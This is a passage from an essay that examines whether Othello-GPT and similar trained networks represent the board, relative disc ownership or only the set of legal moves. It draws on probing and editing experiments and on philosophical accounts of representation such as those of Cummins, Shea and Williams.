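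The untrained RNN is an extreme case that strongly affects these correlations, so they are weak evidence in either direction. But the pattern also appears within most of the network types. Training on Othello lowered the transformer's ratio from 4.5 to 1.9 while making it much more accurate on all three tasks, and the same happened with the RNN and both Mamba networks. A network can therefore score low on the random-label test and still have learned about the board.

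### Do different language models learn the same board?

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) looked for evidence that doesn't depend on probes for particular squares. They trained seven language models on Othello games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of generated games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time.

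Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models two at a time, learning a linear map *W* from one model's activations, *F*₁, to the other's, *F*₂, by minimising ‖*WF*₁ − *F*₂‖. In one version they paired activations from the same point in the same game, and in the other the method inferred the pairs itself. On generated games, the average cosine similarity after mapping was between 74% and 93% in the first version and between 73% and 97% in the second. They take this as strong evidence that the models learn the Othello board.

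The similarity shows that the models learn something in common, but not that they learn the board. Two models that represented only the legal moves, or only the moves so far, could also have similar activations. The models in this comparison were also much less accurate than the headline result suggests, because Yuan and Søgaard had trained them on only 20,000 games. With that many generated games, their top predictions were illegal between 27% and 38% of the time. BART and Mistral had the highest similarity, 97%, but each predicted an illegal move about a third of the time, so what they shared was probably not an accurate representation of the board.

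Yuan and Søgaard also compared the codes for different squares within a model. In their examples, the square whose code was most similar to that of the model's top prediction was next to it on the board. This is evidence that the models learn the layout of the squares, which they would need to track either the board or the legal moves. It doesn't show whether they represent which discs are on those squares.

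### Can a probe tell when a move was illegal?

Cao and colleagues compared how well linear probes can read the board and the rules from Othello-GPT. They replaced moves from randomly generated legal games with illegal ones, then trained probes to recognise the illegal moves from the network's activations after it had read them. The illegal moves were of three kinds: moves onto an occupied square, moves onto an empty square that capture nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player.

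A probe trained to separate legal from illegal moves was 89% accurate, against 50% for guessing. A probe that also had to name the kind of violation was 78% accurate, against 25% for guessing. At the same layer, the board probe labelled over 99% of squares correctly. The board state is therefore easier to decode than the legality of the latest move.

The network has to predict which moves are legal next, and its output weights already extract these from the last layer. It does not need to record whether the previous move was legal, because every move in its training data was. The probe may be detecting a side effect, such as unusual activations after a sequence of moves absent from that data. Cao and colleagues found some sign of this without training a probe. The activations usually changed less than normal after an illegal move, and scoring moves by this difference alone ranked a random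 illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time. They do not claim that the network uses this information.

They also let Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, and 885 of these contained no illegal moves. (The 7.1% chance of an illegal move that they report by move 58 is cumulative over the game.) A network could pass this demanding test just by getting each next move right, since it receives the complete list of earlier moves as input every time.

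Cao and colleagues tested whether the represented board changes as the rules require. They found 1,000 moves that each captured exactly one disc. For each one, they chose another legal move from the same position that left that disc alone and changed nothing on any line through it. For the next player, the disc should be "theirs" after the capture and "mine" after the other move. The probe's score for "theirs" relative to "mine" was on average 14 logits higher after the capture, which multiplies the odds of "theirs" by about a million. The network evidently updates individual discs correctly, but this average includes both discs that affect the next legal moves and discs that don't.

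## What would make one domain the target?

Othello-GPT's activations match the board closely enough that probes can decode the board from them and editing them changes the predicted moves. But the activations also match other things, including the legal moves, and a match alone does not show which of these they are about. Philosophers face the same problem with brains, and several have proposed conditions that a match must meet to count as representation.

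### One structure, many correspondences

Most of these proposals start from structural correspondence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) defines this as a pairing of internal states with external things in which relations among the states preserve a pattern of relations among the things. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. Each of its "place cells" is most active when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together. Joint activity among the cells therefore follows the same pattern as closeness among the spots, although joint activity and closeness are different kinds of relation.

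Structural correspondences are easy to find. There are eight ways to rotate or reflect a square board, and we can swap black and white in each, which gives 16 ways to pair Othello-GPT's internal states with a board. All of them preserve which squares are neighbours, which lie in a line and which discs have the same colour. The game that Li and colleagues used was a mirror image of the official one, and we could redescribe their network in terms of the official board without changing any weights.

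What counts as a correspondence also depends on which relations it has to preserve. On any board where C3 is legal, playing it leads to exactly one next board. A set of legal moves doesn't determine the next set in this way, because boards that share a set, such as those after C4 and D3, can have different sets after the same reply. A continuation tree does determine the next tree, because each move selects one branch. So if the correspondence has to preserve the effects of moves, the relative board, the absolute board (together with whose turn it is) and the continuation tree all qualify, but the legal-move set alone doesn't.

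If correspondence were enough for representation, Othello-GPT would represent all of these domains, along with anything else with the same structure. Williams notes that few defenders of the idea think correspondence is enough.

### What a representation is for

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) distinguishes what a representation fits (its content) from what the system is using it to represent (its target). He imagines a chess program that stores each position as a grid of pieces. While evaluating a king move, the program needs a grid for the position that would follow the opponent's reply. It instead builds a grid for a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects the king move. The grid describes the stalemate accurately and is an error only because the program was using it to represent another position.

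The target comes from the function of producing a representation at that point in the computation. For example, a chess program might have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION. Whatever grid the program stores there has the current position as its target, because the rest of the program is designed to look up the current position in that variable. Cummins argues that a representation's content has to be independent of how the system uses it, since otherwise error would be impossible. The other philosophers discussed here think that how a system uses an internal state partly determines what the state is about.

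Othello-GPT has no named variables and nobody designed its board code. To find the target in Cummins's sense, we would have to know what the later layers need from that code. Suppose the activations encode the disc on D2 as "theirs" when it is "mine". The later layers might need the disc's owner, its colour, or only enough information to tell whether a nearby square is playable. This state could be an error if they need one of these and harmless if they need another.

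### Success that depends on the fit

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) argue in *Structural representations* that an internal structure represents a target only if the system's success depends causally on how similar the two are. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which *X* causes *Y* if, in some circumstances, intervening on *X* alone would change *Y*. Here *X* is the degree of structural similarity and *Y* is the degree of success. For example, if an experimenter could distort a rat's internal map of a maze, the rat should get worse at finding food there, in proportion to the distortion.

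Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that whether the rat finds food depends on the maze as well as the map. This answers a possible objection that only the map matters, since the experimenter changes nothing else. The map by itself determines only what the rat does, and if the experimenter rebuilt the maze to match the distorted map, the rat could do as well as before.

The editing experiments on Othello-GPT compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on an altered board. The errors are high when the activations are unedited, and almost disappear when the activations are edited to match the altered board. Success therefore depends on some kind of fit between the activations and the game. To find out whether the fit that matters is with absolute colours, relative ownership or legal moves, we would need edits that change the fit with one of these and leave the fit with the others alone.

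The fit doesn't have to be perfect. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski point out that useful maps are simplified, and that beyond some point the drawbacks of more detail can outweigh its benefits to a system. So the board could still be the target even if the network represents a few discs wrongly. We would need to know up to what point greater accuracy about the board improves the network's predictions.

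They also distinguish structural representations from detectors, such as the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip bends further as the room gets warmer, so its shapes correspond to the order of the temperatures, but the thermostat doesn't rely on this correspondence. It would work just as well if the shape for 33 °C were closer to the shape for 17 °C than to the one for 34 °C, provided each shape still switched the heating correctly. A map, by contrast, is useless if its parts stand in the wrong relations to one another.

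Othello-GPT's board code might work like a map, with the network relying on similarities between the codes of neighbouring squares, or like a bank of 64 detectors, one for each square. A neuron that responds to an empty square, a "theirs" disc and a "mine" disc in a row is compatible with either, because a network could have a separate neuron for every such combination without relying on those similarities. To test whether the network relies on them, we would have to rearrange the codes so that neighbours no longer resembled each other, adjust the later weights so that they could still read each square, and see whether the predictions got worse.

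### Where the standard of success comes from

This assumes we know what counts as success. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) bases the standard on a system's history. For Shea, a system has the "task function" of producing an outcome if it does so reliably in varied conditions and a stabilising process has helped to preserve that outcome. The process can be natural selection, the outcome's contribution to the organism's own survival, or learning from feedback. A structural correspondence gives an internal state its content if it plays an "unmediated" part in explaining how the system performs its task functions, which means that the explanation does not depend on a further correspondence with something else.

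Frogs, for example, snap at small, black, flying things. Williams explains that, on Shea's account, the habit survived because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious. The frog uses their colour and flight only to pick them out. Its task is therefore to catch food, and it fails if it catches a small, black, flying thing that is not food.

In Othello-GPT's case the stabilising process is training, so applying Shea's account requires knowing which features of the training games shaped the weights and how the network achieves what training rewarded. A program that generates random Othello games has to keep track of the board, work out the legal moves and pick one. The board therefore affects the next move only through the set of legal moves, which suggests that the explanation of Othello-GPT's success might not need to mention the board. But the network has to work out the legal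 moves from the earlier moves, and if it does so by tracking who owns each disc, the explanation will need to mention ownership as well.

### Testing for information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns ideas of this kind into tests for neural networks. The paper proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations *h* on the inputs to a task *D* represent a property *Z* of those inputs.

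| Criterion | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations bear information about *Z* | A probe predicts *Z* well on inputs it was not trained on |
| Use | The system uses this information to perform *D* | Removing the information, while preserving information about other properties, makes the output worse in the way we would expect |
| Misrepresentation | The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent *Z* for some input | Correcting the activations for *Z*, again without disturbing other properties, improves the output in the way we would expect |

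The last test identifies actual cases of misrepresentation, although the criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible. Suppose a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and we suspect that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If we are right, editing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

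The information criterion has a simple mathematical basis. The information that the activations carry about *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. A probe's expected loss can never be lower than *H*(*Z* | *h*), so a probe with a low loss guarantees a minimum amount of information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses Othello-GPT to illustrate how probes can provide this kind of evidence.

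Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that someone might be able to read a word from the ripples its letters made in a pond, but the pond wouldn't represent the word.

The information test allows any kind of probe, so both a nonlinear black/white probe and a linear mine/theirs probe can pass it. The test for use is stricter, because an edit must leave the information unrecoverable by any probe that could plausibly resemble the way later layers read the activations. Harding suggests limiting these to linear probes that are no larger than necessary, but treats this as a provisional rule that evidence about a particular network could overturn. The rule makes a large difference for Othello-GPT, because no linear black/white probe succeeds. To know whether the rule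 holds there, we would have to know whether the later layers read the discs linearly.

We would also have to decide which other properties an edit should preserve. If it's Black's turn, changing the owner of the disc on D4 also changes its colour. Harding accepts that experiments can only approximately leave everything else unchanged, and that the closer they come, the stronger the evidence for a representation. An experimenter could find cases of misrepresentation by looking for positions in which Othello-GPT makes a bad prediction and the probes misclassify a disc, then correcting that disc and checking whether the prediction improves.

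Harding's criteria are relative to a task, which the experimenter chooses. The same activations might pass the test for use when the task is predicting the next move and fail it when the task is working out which colour has more discs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this relativity in a method for particular applications but argues that a general account of representation should avoid it. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Anyone who agrees could call the board code a representation without showing that it can be wrong, though a theory like Cummins's, which starts from error, would not allow that.

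### A match can be a by-product

Williams asks whether a language model trained only on text can represent anything besides text. His examples are language models, and the discussion below applies his argument to Othello-GPT.

His central warning is that a match with one domain may be a by-product of a match with another. When language models process colour words, the similarities among their activations partly follow the similarities among the colours themselves. It is tempting to conclude that the models represent colours. But the ways people use colour words also reflect how similar the colours are. A model might rely only on a match between its activations and patterns of word use, and the match with the colours would then be a side effect. (The match could also be a coincidence, which is a simpler problem.)

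In Othello-GPT, a match with one domain could be a by-product of tracking another. A network that tracked the board perfectly would also match the legal moves, and one that tracked only the legal moves, or local patterns among the move names, would match the board to some extent. Given whose turn it is, a network that matched either absolute colours or relative ownership would also match the other.

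Williams takes two tests from Shea's work for deciding whether a system exploits a correspondence. One, *causal sensitivity*, is whether the system's processing responds to the internal relation that matches the outside one. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differed in hue, and the differences happened to match some pattern in the world. The hues would not represent the pattern, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

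The test concerns *relations* between activations, so it isn't enough to show that changing a single activation changes the output. Williams cites a more relevant study, in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a vector that changed a language model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts could turn "China" into "Beijing" or "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. A model that works this way may be sensitive to the relation between its code for a country and its code for that country's capital.

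To apply this test to Othello-GPT, we would have to know which relations the later layers respond to. Colour and ownership group the discs the same way within any one position, so we would need to compare how the network processes the same black disc on Black's turn and on White's.

*Success relevance* means that the system does better at its task when its internal structure matches a particular domain more closely. Even if activity in a frog's brain happened to match the distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy, and the frog's behaviour depended on that activity, the asteroids' positions would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

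### What next-token training rewards

Success relevance depends on the task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A language model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to state the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict the most likely next word, because most people still write "Warsaw".

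Like Shea, Williams looks to the system's history to decide which domain is the target. Next-token training adjusts a model according to whether it predicted the word that came next, so it stabilises the production of likely continuations. A false continuation counts as a success if it's likely. Later training on human ratings can change the task, because people may prefer an answer for being true or helpful, and those preferences then help shape the model.

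On this account, Othello-GPT's task is to produce likely next moves. For the version trained on random games, this means spreading probability evenly over the legal moves. An even spread would be a poor prediction for the version trained on tournament games, because some legal moves are blunders that experts rarely make. If the rules of Othello changed to forbid diagonal captures, some of the moves Othello-GPT predicts would become illegal. By Williams's standard, those predictions would still be successes, because they would continue the kind of game it was trained on.

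We can't tell which domain a model represents just from knowing its task. Williams points out that a model could represent facts about the world as a step towards predicting text. For example, to continue a passage in the style of someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer. It might also rely only on which city names tend to follow which country names. Similarly, Othello-GPT could represent the board as a step towards predicting moves, or make the same predictions without representing the board.

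To decide between such explanations, Williams proposes editing a model's activations to match each domain more closely, one domain at a time, and comparing how much each edit helps. For a model trained only on prediction, an edit helps if it makes the likely continuations more probable, whether or not they are true. Chen and colleagues pushed a language model's representation of a city away from the city's real latitude and longitude, and the model got worse at naming the country. Williams objects that they scored the answers by whether they were true and tested no rival correspondence, such as one with patterns of word use.

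The test can work only if the two domains differ in some way. Real capitals differ from word patterns, because "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". The board differs from the next legal moves wherever a disc does not affect which squares are playable. An experimenter could correct the network's representation of such a disc and check whether any prediction improved, but would first have to decide whether to score only the next move or later ones as well. The absolute and relative boards are harder to separate, since each determines the other until somebody passes. We would have to know whether any edit could improve the match with one and not the other.

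### Is there a board to be about?

A more basic objection is that Othello-GPT has no board to represent. It receives only the names of moves, and nobody needed a physical board or discs to produce its training games.

Williams discusses a well-known argument of this kind about language models, by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and listens to messages between English speakers stranded there. It becomes so good at predicting the messages that it can cut the cable and reply in one speaker's place. But it has had no contact with coconuts, and nothing connects the word "coconut" to coconuts for it. The problem might seem even worse for Othello-GPT, because its entire vocabulary is 60 arbitrary tokens.

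One reply is that an Othello board is an abstract object defined by the rules of the game. Two people can play by post without owning a set, and the moves so far still determine which discs are black, whether or not anyone works it out. A legal list of moves, together with the rules, can make it true that the disc on D4 is white, whereas the octopus's messages can't make it true that there is a coconut on the island, even if they mention one. The state of the board is therefore a property of the network's input, the kind of property that Harding's criteria cover.

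Nobody can have causal contact with an abstract board, so the reply would fail if representation always required such contact. Structural accounts don't require it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe an imaginary system with no senses but with an internal process that simulates its changing surroundings. They argue that only the similarity between the simulation and the surroundings can explain how the system copes. They add that a real system would need some way to correct its errors. Othello-GPT never receives a correction about a disc, but during training the next move in each list provided indirect feedback on whatever it had computed about the board.

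The reply depends on the rules as well as the moves. Othello-GPT could only have learned the rules from the games it was trained on, and those games would be the same whether we stated the rules in terms of black and white or of the current player and the opponent. The relative board, the absolute board and the legal-move set are all abstract objects, and the rules define them equally well. The reply therefore gives the network something to represent without favouring any of the three candidates.

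## Is "mine or theirs" what is represented, or only how it is encoded?

A weighted sum of Othello-GPT's activations can give the owner of a disc but not its colour. It is tempting to conclude that the network represents ownership, but the probe results alone do not show this. In full, the argument has three premises:

1. Each layer reads the residual stream through weighted sums.
2. A weighted sum can give the owner of the disc on a square, but not its colour.
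3. The network represents whatever its layers can read in this direct way, and nothing else.

If all three are true, Othello-GPT represents who owns each disc and not what colour it is.

### Do later layers read only weighted sums?

The first premise comes from the design of transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that every layer begins by applying a linear transformation to the residual stream. They set aside a rescaling step at the start of each layer, most of which can be folded into the layer's weights. Each neuron in Othello-GPT therefore starts from a weighted sum of the same 512 numbers that a linear probe uses. If a fact has its own direction, any neuron can use it immediately.

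But the weighted sum is only the first step. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects that a function that starts with a linear transformation is "no more linear for it". Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its sum, and a second set of weights combines the results. This is the same design as a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer. Attention heads can multiply as well. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the weight that a head gives to an earlier move depends on

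*x*ᵢᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K *x*ⱼ,

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the vectors for the current and the earlier move, and *W*_Q and *W*_K are two of the head's weight matrices. This is a product of something read from one vector and something read from the other.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* concludes that researchers should judge linear methods by their results, not by arguments from the architecture. These methods work well on Othello-GPT, where adding an ownership direction changes the predicted moves as expected. This supports the claim that the network uses ownership, but it doesn't rule out that later layers can also compute colour.

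### How hard is it for the network to get colour?

The second premise is true of a linear probe, but the network could compute colour in one further step. As shown earlier, combining a disc's owner with the turn takes two ReLU neurons, so all 64 squares would need 128. Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons in each layer, so if they behave roughly like ReLUs, a sixteenth of one layer could compute the colours on the whole board. This computation would also need information about whose turn it is, which Baldwin's probes could read from a similar network.

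The neurons that Nanda and Singh and colleagues examined seem to use ownership without this conversion, but many neurons do not fit a simple rule. Millière and Buckner note that, in general, even if we can decode something linearly from a network, the network may also encode information nonlinearly and use it later. So the second premise shows that ownership is available sooner than colour, not that colour is unavailable.

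### Does a network represent whatever it can read directly?

The third premise is the hardest to defend, partly because it doesn't identify a single thing that the board representation is about. Linear probes can also decode which discs the latest move captured, and the network's output weights decode the legal moves from the last layer.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* describes a case where the same activations support two descriptions of the same fact. Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer to multiply multi-digit numbers. Its activations form a cluster for each digit, and a linear probe can identify which digit the network is about to produce. The ten clusters also lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. A digit's position around its pentagon reflects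 its remainder after division by five. Parity and remainder together determine the digit, so "7" and "odd, remainder 2" are equivalent. We can't determine which of them the network represents just from what can be read out directly.

The way we write something can also make some facts about it easier to see without changing what the writing stands for. We can tell at a glance whether a number is divisible by ten when it is in decimal but not when it is in binary, where we can instead tell whether it is divisible by eight. Yet we would not normally say that 40 and its binary form, 101000, stand for different numbers.

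The premise is more plausible as a claim about evidence. Nanda and colleagues suggest that linear representations may emerge because a matrix multiplication can easily extract a different subset of linearly represented features for each neuron. If so, training should tend to give each fact that many neurons need its own direction, and finding a direction for ownership is a reason to expect that later layers use ownership. That would not settle whether the representation is *about* ownership.

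### Distance or squared distance?

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white may not be sensible labels for the model, even if they seem so to a person looking at a board. They add that mine and theirs make perfect sense in hindsight, because the game treats both players alike.

They illustrate the problem with a network that has a perfect model of the physical world and calculates the gravitational force between two objects. Newton's law gives this force as

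*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂/*d*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *d* is the distance and *G* is a constant. Suppose we find a neuron whose activity equals *d*². We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance. But the law uses the square of the distance, so we could also say that the neuron represents squared distance, and does so linearly. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

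This may be too large a concession, because the observer chooses the labels but not what the network does with the neuron. The network is using squared distance if the next layer divides by the neuron's activity directly, and distance if it takes the square root first. In the same way, we can check whether the neurons that find legal moves respond to owners or to colours.

The example also differs from Othello because distances are never negative, so *d* can be worked out from *d*² alone. If distances were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, even the best linear probe on *d*² would account for 15/16 of the variation in *d*. A disc's owner, by contrast, accounts for almost none of the variation in its colour when both players' turns are equally common. It is therefore easier to treat distance and squared distance as one content than to treat a disc's owner and colour that way.

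### A test that ignores the difference

One way to avoid choosing between the labels is to use the random-label test of Vafa and colleagues. They note that an ordinary probe gives different results for the standard board and for one that "inverts" with the turn. Their test gives the same result for both unless a player has passed, which is rare in the first ten moves, where all the test positions come from.

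This makes sense for the question Vafa and colleagues asked, which is whether a network has learned the states of the game at all. The test can show that a network treats two routes to the same position differently, or that it fails to distinguish positions that it should. But a network with perfect scores could represent the board either in absolute colours or as "mine" and "theirs".

Some of their other tests do depend on how the state is described. In their planetary orbit experiments, they fine-tuned a network to predict linear functions of the planets' state. A function that is linear in distance is not linear in squared distance, so describing the same state differently would have produced different tasks. Their three extra Othello tasks are all defined in terms of absolute colours, such as predicting whether there are more black or white discs.

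An experimenter could add a relative version of that task, asking whether the player to move has more discs, and compare how many examples a network needs to learn each version. If the network stores ownership, the relative version should need fewer. But this would again measure which description is more convenient for the network, and the decimal and binary numerals show that one description can be more convenient than another with the same content. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the experimenter to specify a world model in advance, which limits its use for finding the exact representation inside a network.

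### One content or two?

We could describe the relative and absolute boards as two notations for the same content. A car's navigation screen can show a map with north at the top or with the direction of travel at the top. Only the second map rotates when the car turns, but both show the same streets, and anyone who knows which way the car is facing can convert one into the other. Similarly, anyone who knows whose turn it is in Othello can convert ownership into colour, even after a pass.

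Alternatively, we could say that the boards differ in content because they group positions differently. "D4 is mine" is true when D4 holds a black disc on Black's turn or a white disc on White's turn, while "D4 is black" is true when it holds a black disc, whoever's turn it is.

The disagreement depends partly on whether we assign content to the whole board or to each square. If nobody has passed, each absolute board matches exactly one relative board, so the two descriptions group whole boards in the same way and differ only over individual squares. Othello-GPT seems to encode each square separately, since an experimenter can change the encoded owner of one disc and the predicted moves change to match. If each square's encoding has its own content, that content is more plausibly ownership than colour, because the encoding doesn't determine the disc's colour unless we also know whose turn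 it is.

The two descriptions also give different error counts. Suppose the network correctly encodes whose turn it is and who owns each of the 20 discs in a position. We could reverse the ownership code, the turn code, or both. The table shows what would then be wrong, with each disc's colour worked out from the network's own codes for ownership and turn. The last column assumes that later layers find the legal moves from ownership alone.

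| What we reverse | Discs with the wrong owner | Discs with the wrong colour | Predicted moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 20 | 20 | Those of the other player |
| Turn | 0 | 20 | Correct |
| Both | 20 | 0 | Those of the other player |

If we reverse only the turn, every colour is wrong but the predictions don't get worse. If we reverse both the turn and the ownership of every square, every colour is right but the network predicts moves for the wrong player. The network's success therefore depends on getting ownership right, not colour, which is the kind of difference Shea and Williams look for when they ask which correspondence explains a system's success. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues edited squares but not the turn, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

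Someone who thinks the boards are two notations could reply that the table unfairly builds colour out of two separate codes. If later layers never combine those codes, the experimenter has put the coloured board together, not the network. But anyone who replies this way gives up the idea that the network represents colour as well as ownership. They are left with the relative board, which shows which discs belong together and which group belongs to the next player, without naming the colours.

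### What stays the same from move to move

Structural accounts of representation can also support the relative board, if they compare successive positions. Within one position the two boards have the same pattern, but a move changes them differently. In the earlier example, a move changed three squares on the absolute board and 19 on the relative one.

We can turn this into a prediction about the activations. Suppose the code for each disc is +1 or −1 along its own direction, with all the directions at right angles. If a move captures *k* of the *n* discs already on the board, the squared distance between the old and new codes for those discs is

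4(*n* − *k*) for a relative code, and 4*k* for an absolute code.

With 20 discs and two captures, this gives 72 for the relative code and 8 for the absolute one. A relative code should therefore change less when a move captures more discs. The ownership probes are accurate on successive moves, so the part of the activations they read must roughly follow this pattern. Similar codes then correspond to similar relative boards, but often to very different absolute ones.

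We can also preserve the absolute board by reading +1 as "black" when Black is to move and "white" when White is to move. This mapping is consistent, but it changes every turn. To rule it out, a structural account needs a reason to prefer a fixed mapping.

The network's weights give a reason to think that relative ownership is what is represented. A neuron applies the same weights after every move, so a value of +1 for D4 contributes to its activity in the same way on Black's turn and on White's. In all positions with this value, D4 has the same owner relative to the player to move, but the disc may be black or white. This argument doesn't require the network to compare one board with the next, which matters because Othello-GPT does not update a stored board.

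Attention heads might depend more directly on the relation between turns. A head in a later layer could copy information about a disc from the vector for an earlier move. If that move was an odd number of places back, the other player was about to move then, so the head would have to swap "mine" and "theirs". If it was an even number of places back, the labels could stay the same. A head moves information with fixed weights, so one that copied from both kinds of move would get one kind wrong. Heads that attend only to alternate moves, like those that Nanda and colleagues found in the first layer, would avoid this problem. An experimenter could check whether heads in later layers that attend an odd number of places back reverse the ownership directions, which an absolute code would not require.

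### Whose discs are "mine"?

Describing a disc as "belonging to the player to move" seems to cover everything the experiments support. Calling it "mine" also suggests that the network has a side, but Othello-GPT predicts Black's and White's moves with the same weights, and it doesn't play during training, since every move comes from a finished game.

Researchers use different names for this encoding, but mostly define it by whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues use the labels "mine" and "yours", and even refer to moves by "me" and "you", but they assign these labels by odd and even timesteps. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* calls the perspective "egocentric", but its labels are "current" and "opponent", which also depend only on whose turn it is. Millière and Buckner call the representation "player-centric" and find that it suits the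 model's role of playing alternately as White and Black. Their description comes closest to treating the network as a player, but a network that plays both colours has no side of its own. None of these works claims that Othello-GPT represents itself.

"Egocentric" could be misleading if it brings animals to mind. When an animal's brain encodes something as "to the left", the code is centred on the same body from one moment to the next, whereas the centre of Othello-GPT's code switches between the two players.

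In a network trained to play only as White, "mine" might have the stronger meaning of belonging to the side the network plays. We could test this by examining its activations when Black was about to move. White's discs would be encoded as "theirs" if the code followed the player to move, but still as "mine" if it followed the network's own side. We can't make this comparison with Othello-GPT, because it doesn't play a side.

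Even "the player to move" may be too specific, since we don't know what happens to the labels when a player passes. We could also describe the code without mentioning players, because the rules for moving use ownership only to determine which discs the next move can capture and which can close off the other end of a line. Labels such as "capturable" and "enclosing" would give the same probe results and the same edits.

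The word "black" has a similar problem. The lists of moves would be the same if the colours were swapped, so all that distinguishes Black in them is moving first. For Othello-GPT, then, "black" could mean at most "belonging to the player who started the game". The black-or-white board and the mine-or-theirs board both label discs by their relation to a player, but only the player about to move matters for predicting what comes next.

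## Is a wrong board with the right legal moves a mistake?

Suppose Othello-GPT encodes one disc with the wrong owner but still predicts exactly the right moves. The network has misrepresented the disc if its code represents the relative board, but it has made no error if the code represents the set of legal moves.

### One wrong disc

Consider an endgame in which Black is to move and only A1 and H2 are empty. White has discs on B1, F8, G8 and H8, and every other disc is black. Black's only legal move is A1, which captures B1. White can then play H2, which captures the five discs from H3 to H7 and fills the board. (This is an invented position, and perhaps no real game reaches it.)

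Now suppose that the network gets the owner of exactly one disc wrong.

| Disc with the wrong owner | Black's legal moves on the encoded board | What can follow A1 on the encoded board |
|---|---|---|
| None | A1 | H2 |
| B1 | None | (A1 is not legal) |
| H8 | A1 | Nothing, because the game ends |
| E4 | A1 | H2 |

An error about B1 is a mistake on any view, because it makes the only legal move look illegal. An error about H8 leaves the next move right but makes the continuation tree wrong. An error about E4 leaves both right and makes only the final count of discs wrong. E4 shares no row, column or diagonal with A1 or H2, so neither move can capture it or use it to enclose other discs.

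When Vafa and colleagues had Mamba models reconstruct whole boards, the reconstructed boards often contained wrong discs but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones.

Wrong boards with the right legal moves are hard to identify in Othello-GPT, because the error may be in the probe instead of the network. Harding's test for misrepresentation, which is to correct the code for the disc and see whether the prediction improves, would normally help. But with H8 and E4 the next prediction is already right, so correcting the code can't improve it, whether the code or the probe was wrong. The rest of the argument therefore assumes that the code is wrong.

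### The argument for legal moves

In the random games, each move that Othello-GPT learns to predict is an even draw from the legal-move set *L*. Once we know *L*, the rest of the board tells us nothing more about the draw:

P(move | board, *L*) = P(move | *L*) = 1/|*L*|,

where |*L*| is the number of legal moves. The training loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual move. With eight legal moves, the lowest average loss possible is ln 8, or about 2.08. A network that had the whole board could reach this figure, and so could a network that had only the list of eight moves.

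Training could therefore have favoured information about the board only because it helped the network find the legal moves. If what a state is for depends on what training rewarded, as Shea and Williams hold, the board code might seem to be for getting the legal-move set right. Its mismatches with the actual board at H8 and E4 would then not count as errors.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) defend a general principle that seems to support this. They argue that a language model learns to distinguish two kinds of input only if the distinction helps it choose between outputs. They compare this with the philosopher John Dewey's view that we test ideas by the consequences of acting on them.

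The principle applies only to distinctions that never affect which moves are legal. The owner of E4 does not affect them in this endgame, but it does in many other positions, and the network uses the same weights in all of them. The principle therefore gives no reason to expect the network to ignore E4. The lists of moves never depend on absolute colour, so the principle does give a reason not to expect a separate code for it.

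The argument also depends on the training games being random. Tournament players choose among the legal moves, and a disc that has no effect on legality can still affect which move is best. Li and colleagues mapped which squares affect a prediction, and Beckmann and Queloz discuss an example. When the network trained on random games predicted C7, which captures D6, only D6 had a large effect, while a map for the network trained on tournament games also highlighted distant squares such as C2. Getting the same disc wrong could therefore be harmless in the random-game network but worsen the tournament network's prediction.

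### The reply: legality is what needs explaining

Saying that Othello-GPT predicts legal moves because it represents them tells us little more than that it succeeds. Millière and Buckner use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for a similar mistake, which is to think that describing a language model as merely predicting the next token settles how it does so. An explanation of Othello-GPT has to show how it gets from a list of earlier moves to the legal next ones, even in games that begin with a move missing from its training data.

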